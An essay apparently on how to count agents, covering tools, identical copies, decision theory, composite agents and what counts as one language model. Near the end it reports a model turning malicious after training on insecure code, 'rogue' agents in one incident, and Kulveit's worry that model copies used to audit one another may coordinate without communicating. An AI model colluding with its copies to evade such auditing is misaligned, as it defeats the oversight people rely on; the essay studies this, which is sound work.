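In principle, this method could treat a cane as part of the walker during a walk and as part of the environment after the walker puts it down, as Clark wants. Nobody has yet tried it on a person with a tool. I suspect it would count too many objects as part of the person. In the cradle, balls that moved together always got the same label, and a shopping bag moves with the walker's hand about as closely as a cane does.

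The method also can't represent nested objects in a single result. Each particle gets one label at a time, so a particle in the nucleus can't also count as part of the whole cell. The objects it finds need not be agents, since one of them is a flame. Beck and Ramstead say that good labels are useful for prediction and have no deeper metaphysical significance.

### Tools that learn

Causal discovery asks a different question about the cane, which is whether it makes any decisions. Suppose an experimenter covers the pavement with ice on every walk for a month. The walker learns to press more lightly and take shorter steps. The cane responds to a given push exactly as it did before. Its mechanism doesn't change when its effects do, so it makes no decisions, and the test finds one agent. (As with the clerk's calculator, the test can't show whether the cane is part of that agent.)

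Now suppose the walker buys an electronic cane that buzzes when an obstacle is less than a metre away. If that distance is fixed, the cane still makes no decisions. But another model might record collisions and adjust the distance to prevent them. If the walker started carrying a heavy rucksack and took longer to stop, this cane would learn to buzz earlier. If the experimenter disconnected the buzzer, the distance setting would no longer affect collisions, and a cane that learned only from its effects would not change the setting. The adjusting cane therefore makes decisions, and collisions are its utility node.

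Whether the cane is a second agent depends on what the walker wants. If the walker cares only about arriving on time, the two have separate goals and the test counts two agents. If the walker also wants to avoid collisions, both sets of decisions serve the same utility, and the colouring rule merges the two into one agent, as it does in the assistance game. It seems odd that a walker and a cane should become a single agent because the walker starts to care about avoiding collisions.

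A learning tool could still meet Clark and Chalmers' conditions for being part of someone's mind, since those conditions don't require the tool to be passive. They even suggest that another person, such as an accountant, could hold some of our beliefs. An accountant whom ten clients trusted completely could then be part of ten minds. If the accountant cared only about earning fees and each client only about their own money, the causal test would count eleven agents. On Clark and Chalmers' view, the ten clients would overlap because each would include the accountant.

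## How many agents are identical copies running in parallel?

A firm can run several copies of the same accounting program, and a test may count them as one agent in some arrangements and as several in others. If the firm keeps a backup computer in step with its main one, the two copies are always in the same state and receive the same inputs. Copies in different branches process different invoices. Copies can also send one another messages, for instance to agree which of them will check which invoice.

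### Two bits that always match

The simplest pair of copies is two bits, X and Y, that hold their values from step to step. Someone tosses a coin once and gives both bits the same starting value. (The example is new, but the scores follow the published definitions.)

As before, each bit has a self-prediction score of 1 bit. The colonial score counts only what X adds for someone who already knows its environment. Here that environment is Y, which always matches X, so X adds nothing:

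I(X′; X | Y) = H(X′ | Y) − H(X′ | X, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0

The pair has only two possible states, both 0 or both 1, so it scores 1 bit, or half a bit per part, whereas two unrelated bits scored 2.

| Score | X alone | Y alone | Pair | Candidates that score at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Self-prediction per part | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Colonial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

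The self-prediction score is calculated for each candidate separately, so it isn't affected by X and Y carrying the same bit. In the colonial score, each bit is the other's environment, so X and Y each score 0, while the pair has no environment and scores a full bit. Fixing Y at 0 would raise X's colonial score from 0 to 1 without changing anything about X.

Integrated information depends on the wiring, so its calculation includes mismatched values that never occur in the record. No signal passes between the bits, so under the theory they form two complexes, as unrelated bits do.

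Biehl's method gives the strangest count. Over three steps there are six values, all the same, so any two or more of them make one another more probable. Each such group scores 1 bit, which gives 2⁶ − 6 − 1 = 57 entities. Two unrelated bits produced eight entities, none of which included both bits.

It seems best to count the matching bits as two, because each would carry on if the other broke. But nobody could tell this from the record alone, because bits that start with the same value and swap values at every step would produce the same record as bits that hold their values. Integrated information gives two complexes for the bits that hold and one for the bits that swap, while any score based only on the record must give the same answer for both.

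Copies seldom stay in the same state for long. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of flipping at every step, independently of the other. After 50 steps, the bits match in only about 57% of runs. X's self-prediction score is 0.92 throughout, but its colonial score rises from 0 to 0.91. If the pass mark for the colonial score is 0.5, only the pair passes at the start, but X, Y and the pair all pass 50 steps later, even though the wiring hasn't changed.

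### Does a duplicate add anything?

In "Quantity of Experience" (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. In one of his arguments, he supposes that the universe is so large that every possible human experience occurs in it somewhere. If identical experiences counted as one, hurting someone would add no pain to the world, because exactly the same pain would exist elsewhere anyway. Bostrom finds this unacceptable. He also argues that in cases between one brain and two, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

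Bostrom counts experiences rather than agents, and his argument about pain doesn't apply to a payment program that feels nothing. But a similar argument applies to effects. If the main computer and its backup each send a supplier £100, the firm loses £200, and counting only one payer would give the wrong total. This supports counting two systems, but it doesn't show that either is an agent, since two leaking pipes also lose twice as much water as one.

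The three rules for counting agents all give whole numbers, so none of them can produce fractions like his. That may be a weakness of the rules, because when two bits drift apart gradually, any choice of the step at which one individual becomes two is arbitrary.

### The same program in Leeds and Lisbon

Suppose a firm runs one copy of a learning program in its Leeds branch and another in its Lisbon branch. If each copy adjusts its decisions only to save money for its own branch, the terminal edges form two separate groups, and causal discovery counts two agents. If both copies adjust their decisions to save money for the whole firm, the colouring rule merges them into one agent. The test would give the same counts for two completely different programs, so being copies doesn't affect the result.

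In practice, copies often don't learn separately. Both branches may read their decision rule from one central file, which the firm revises using results from both. The proof by Kenton and colleagues requires that an experimenter be able to replace the rule in Leeds without changing the rule in Lisbon, and the shared file prevents this. We could redraw the graph with the central file as a single decision that affects both branches' money. Terminal edges would then run from both utility nodes to that decision, giving one agent. The count therefore depends on whether we treat the copies' choices or the file as the decision, much as the thermometer's role depended on whether the graph included its blueprint.

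*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, a post about how training affects whether programs help one another, distinguishes several things that copies may share. One model could solve two parts of a maths problem in separate conversations, both of which are rewarded if the combined answer is right. Two different models could take turns in one conversation while the trainer rewards them as a single player. In both cases, causal discovery would tend to merge the systems because they share a reward.

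Systems can also share computation without sharing a reward. In another of the post's examples, one model plays three players within the same context, each with its own reward. Training gives no player a direct incentive to earn another's reward. But unless the trainer prevents it, training shapes most of the model's internal processing to help all three. There would be three agents if counted by reward and one if counted by shared processing.

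### One decision, two prisoners

Copies in the same state also make the same choice. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss what such a copy should do in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. The table shows what the agent receives.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
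|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. If both follow this reasoning, both defect and get $1,000 each.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should instead treat her choice as the output of a mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results. Her twin computes the same function, so the two choices can't differ. Only the top left and bottom right cells are possible, so she should cooperate and take the million.

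The twins' dilemma exists only because there are two agents, even though there is only one decision to make. Each twin wants money for herself, whereas someone who received both payments would simply choose the largest total, $2,000,000. Functional decision theory therefore involves one function and two sets of interests, and it can be used to work out how each twin should choose without counting the agents.

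Copies can also be worse at acting together than a single agent would be. Suppose two copies of a program each have time to check one invoice, and there are two invoices to check. If the copies are in the same state and receive the same inputs, a fixed rule will send both to the same invoice. If each tosses its own coin, they will cover both invoices only half the time. Ten copies that choose at random among ten invoices will cover them all about once in 2,756 attempts:

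10! ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.00036

A single agent in charge of all ten would never miss one. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether a group acts as one rational agent would, and these ten copies do not.

The remedy is to number the copies from 1 to 10 and have each check the invoice with its own number. They then act as one agent would, but only because their inputs now differ, so copies may need to differ to act as a unit. Messages would also help once something has made the copies differ, because one copy could propose a division of the work and the others could accept it.

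The philosopher William MacAskill raises a further difficulty, that whether two systems run the same algorithm can depend on how people interpret their symbols. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreigners use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it as we do.

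This is less of a problem for exact copies, which will match on any consistent interpretation, than for systems that are merely similar, such as two versions of a program. To determine how far one version's choice would carry over to the other, the theory has to consider a function giving an output other than the one it actually gives, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no complete account of how to do this.

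### Ten copies in a committee

Lee and colleagues' model of composite agents has a precise result about copies. In the example with three suppliers, a clerk and a manager pooled their preferences with equal weights, and each gained 0.13. Suppose we replace the clerk with ten identical clerks who share the clerk's weight. Each then has a weight of 1/20, and multiplying their contributions gives

(P_clerk^(1/20))¹⁰ = P_clerk^(1/2)

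This is what the single clerk contributed, so the group's distribution doesn't change. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general and that each copy gains exactly as much from joining the group as the original did. They call this property cloning invariance.

This result depends on the copies sharing one weight. If each of the ten clerks had as much weight as the manager, the probability of switching to the clerk's favourite alternative would rise from 1.1% to 6.8%. The manager's average utility would be −0.57 in the group, compared with −0.33 alone, so the manager would do better to leave. (These figures are not from the paper.) Whoever assigns the weights must first decide whether ten copies deserve ten votes or one. Cloning invariance shows that the number of copies needn't affect the group's behaviour, so nobody could work out the number from that behaviour.

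If the ten clerks form a group without the manager, pooling changes nothing, so nobody gains or loses. Lee and colleagues define a weak standard for a composite agent, under which no member may lose, and a strict one, under which every member must gain. Identical copies meet only the weak standard. Counting the clerks and any group that qualifies therefore gives eleven agents under the weak standard and ten under the strict one.

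One might try to get round the strict standard by making the copies differ slightly. Lee and colleagues have a theorem to rule this out. They fix the group's distribution P and write each member's distribution as a small change to it:

Pᵢ(o) ∝ P(o) × e^(ε hᵢ(o))

Here hᵢ says which outcomes member i favours more or less than the group does, and ε is a small number. The changes must cancel out when weighted by the members' influence, or the pool would no longer be P. For small ε, member i's gain is approximately

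−ε × Cov(hᵢ, log P)

where Cov is the covariance, calculated with the group's probabilities. It is positive if the member leans towards outcomes the group already favours. A member who is less decisive than the group therefore gains. Since the changes cancel out, some other member must be more decisive than the group, and that member loses.

For instance, suppose a group consists of two near-copies with equal weights. The first gives "keep the present supplier" a probability of 78.4%, and the second gives it 81.6%. The group gives it 80%, and gives A and B 10% each. The first near-copy gains 0.033 by joining the group, and the second loses 0.034.

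However, the theorem doesn't apply when all the covariances are zero. Suppose a group gives the present supplier 98%, and A and B 1% each. One near-copy gives A about 1.1% and B about 0.9%, and the other does the reverse. Neither is more or less decisive than the group in the relevant sense, so their approximate gains are zero, but the exact gain is about 0.00025 for each. The strict standard requires only that gains be positive, so these two near-copies would count as a composite agent. Requiring a minimum gain would exclude them, but it would add another arbitrary threshold.

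### What is one language model?

Language models make counting copies a practical problem, because one company may run the same model in a great many conversations at once. Suppose a firm has four such conversations in a day. Model M runs on servers 1 and 2, and N, an updated version of M, runs on server 3.

- Conversation 1 starts on server 1 and moves to server 2.
- Conversation 2 stays on server 1.
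- Conversation 3 starts with M on server 2 and then passes to N on server 3.
- Conversation 4 stays on server 2, but halfway through, a user persuades M to drop its usual helpful manner and play a swindler.

| Unit | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | A model and its updates | 1 |
| Model | One set of weights (the numbers fixed by training) | 2 |
| Character | One personality, in whichever model | 2 |
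| Character in a model | One personality in one set of weights | 3 |
| Physical instance | One server running one model | 3 |
| Thread | One conversation | 4 |
| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation | 5 |
| Character in a virtual instance | One personality of one model in one conversation | 6 |

These candidates overlap. Conversation 3 shares parts with both models but lies inside neither, and all four conversations involve model M.

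Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires belong to threads. As *Where is the Mind?* recounts, he rejects the model as the quasi-agent because it is an abstract function that might not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from machines in New York, Texas and California.

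*Where is the Mind?* favors virtual instances because, as a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each word or part of a word and uses them later. By the 101st step, the model Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers. The stored results can include something like a plan. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line.

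If another model takes over a conversation, it receives the transcript but can't use the stored results, so it has to read everything again and may settle on a different rhyme. *Where is the Mind?* therefore counts two successive minds in a conversation like number 3. If the same model moves to another server, it usually has to read the transcript again too, but it rebuilds almost exactly the same results. The paper accepts that this could be described as either one interrupted instance or two successive ones, so the example would contain five or six virtual instances.

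According to *Where is the Mind?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks all these units are too large. In his view, successive steps of a language model have too little in common for anything to persist through them, so the character in a conversation is an illusion. The stored results are a good reply to this, but they are a better argument about minds than about agents. If conversation 3 is about a disputed invoice, N can keep pursuing the refund M was pursuing, because the transcript records the aim. A supplier who wants to predict the next message needs to know that aim, but may not need to know that the model has changed. This favours the thread as the unit of agency, even if the virtual instance is the better unit of thought.

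One weakness of the thread is that its continuity depends on the text someone supplies at each call, since the model, as Perrier and Bennett point out, keeps no memory between calls. If a user deletes a promise from the transcript, later calls have no record of it. They add that when several agents run on one model, it can be hard to distinguish the agents from one another or from the model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these interactions and offering no account of experience. That may be a serious gap in a theory of what we are talking to, but it matters less for counting agents.

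### Characters and crowds

Characters are a less obvious unit to count, but some evidence suggests that they are more than passing roles. In one experiment described in *Where is the Mind?*, researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Other researchers had models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, although two other models needed eight and nineteen. These results suggest that training can select a whole personality, which then recurs in many conversations. *Where is the Mind?* takes this as support for two further views, one that an individual is a persona in a virtual instance and the other that it is a persona in a model.

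In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Kulveit argues that a character can also outlive its model. With enough examples of how a character behaves, someone could train a different model to play it fairly faithfully. He compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, which suggests many individuals, but the shared roots suggest one. A cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but no connection to the roots.

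The cutting is like a copy of a program on an isolated computer, and two trunks in the grove are more like copies that exchange messages. The two cases differ under integrated information, because copies that affect one another strongly enough can become a single complex. In causal discovery, the colouring rule merges copies that share a goal, and how much the copies communicate makes no difference if their goals are separate.

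Reports about real systems need a unit for counting agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in one incident. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* describes each one as an OpenAI agent intended to operate in isolation.

Kulveit's practical concern is with safety schemes that set AI systems against each other, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to stage because whatever controls one hand knows too much about what the other will do. A firm that asks one copy of a model to prepare its accounts and another to audit them may have the same problem. Even if the copies never communicate, each may expect the other to reason as it does, which Kulveit thinks can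 be enough for them to coordinate. The auditor may also miss the first copy's errors. Giving the auditor a different goal would make the two copies separate agents under causal discovery, but they could still share blind spots.
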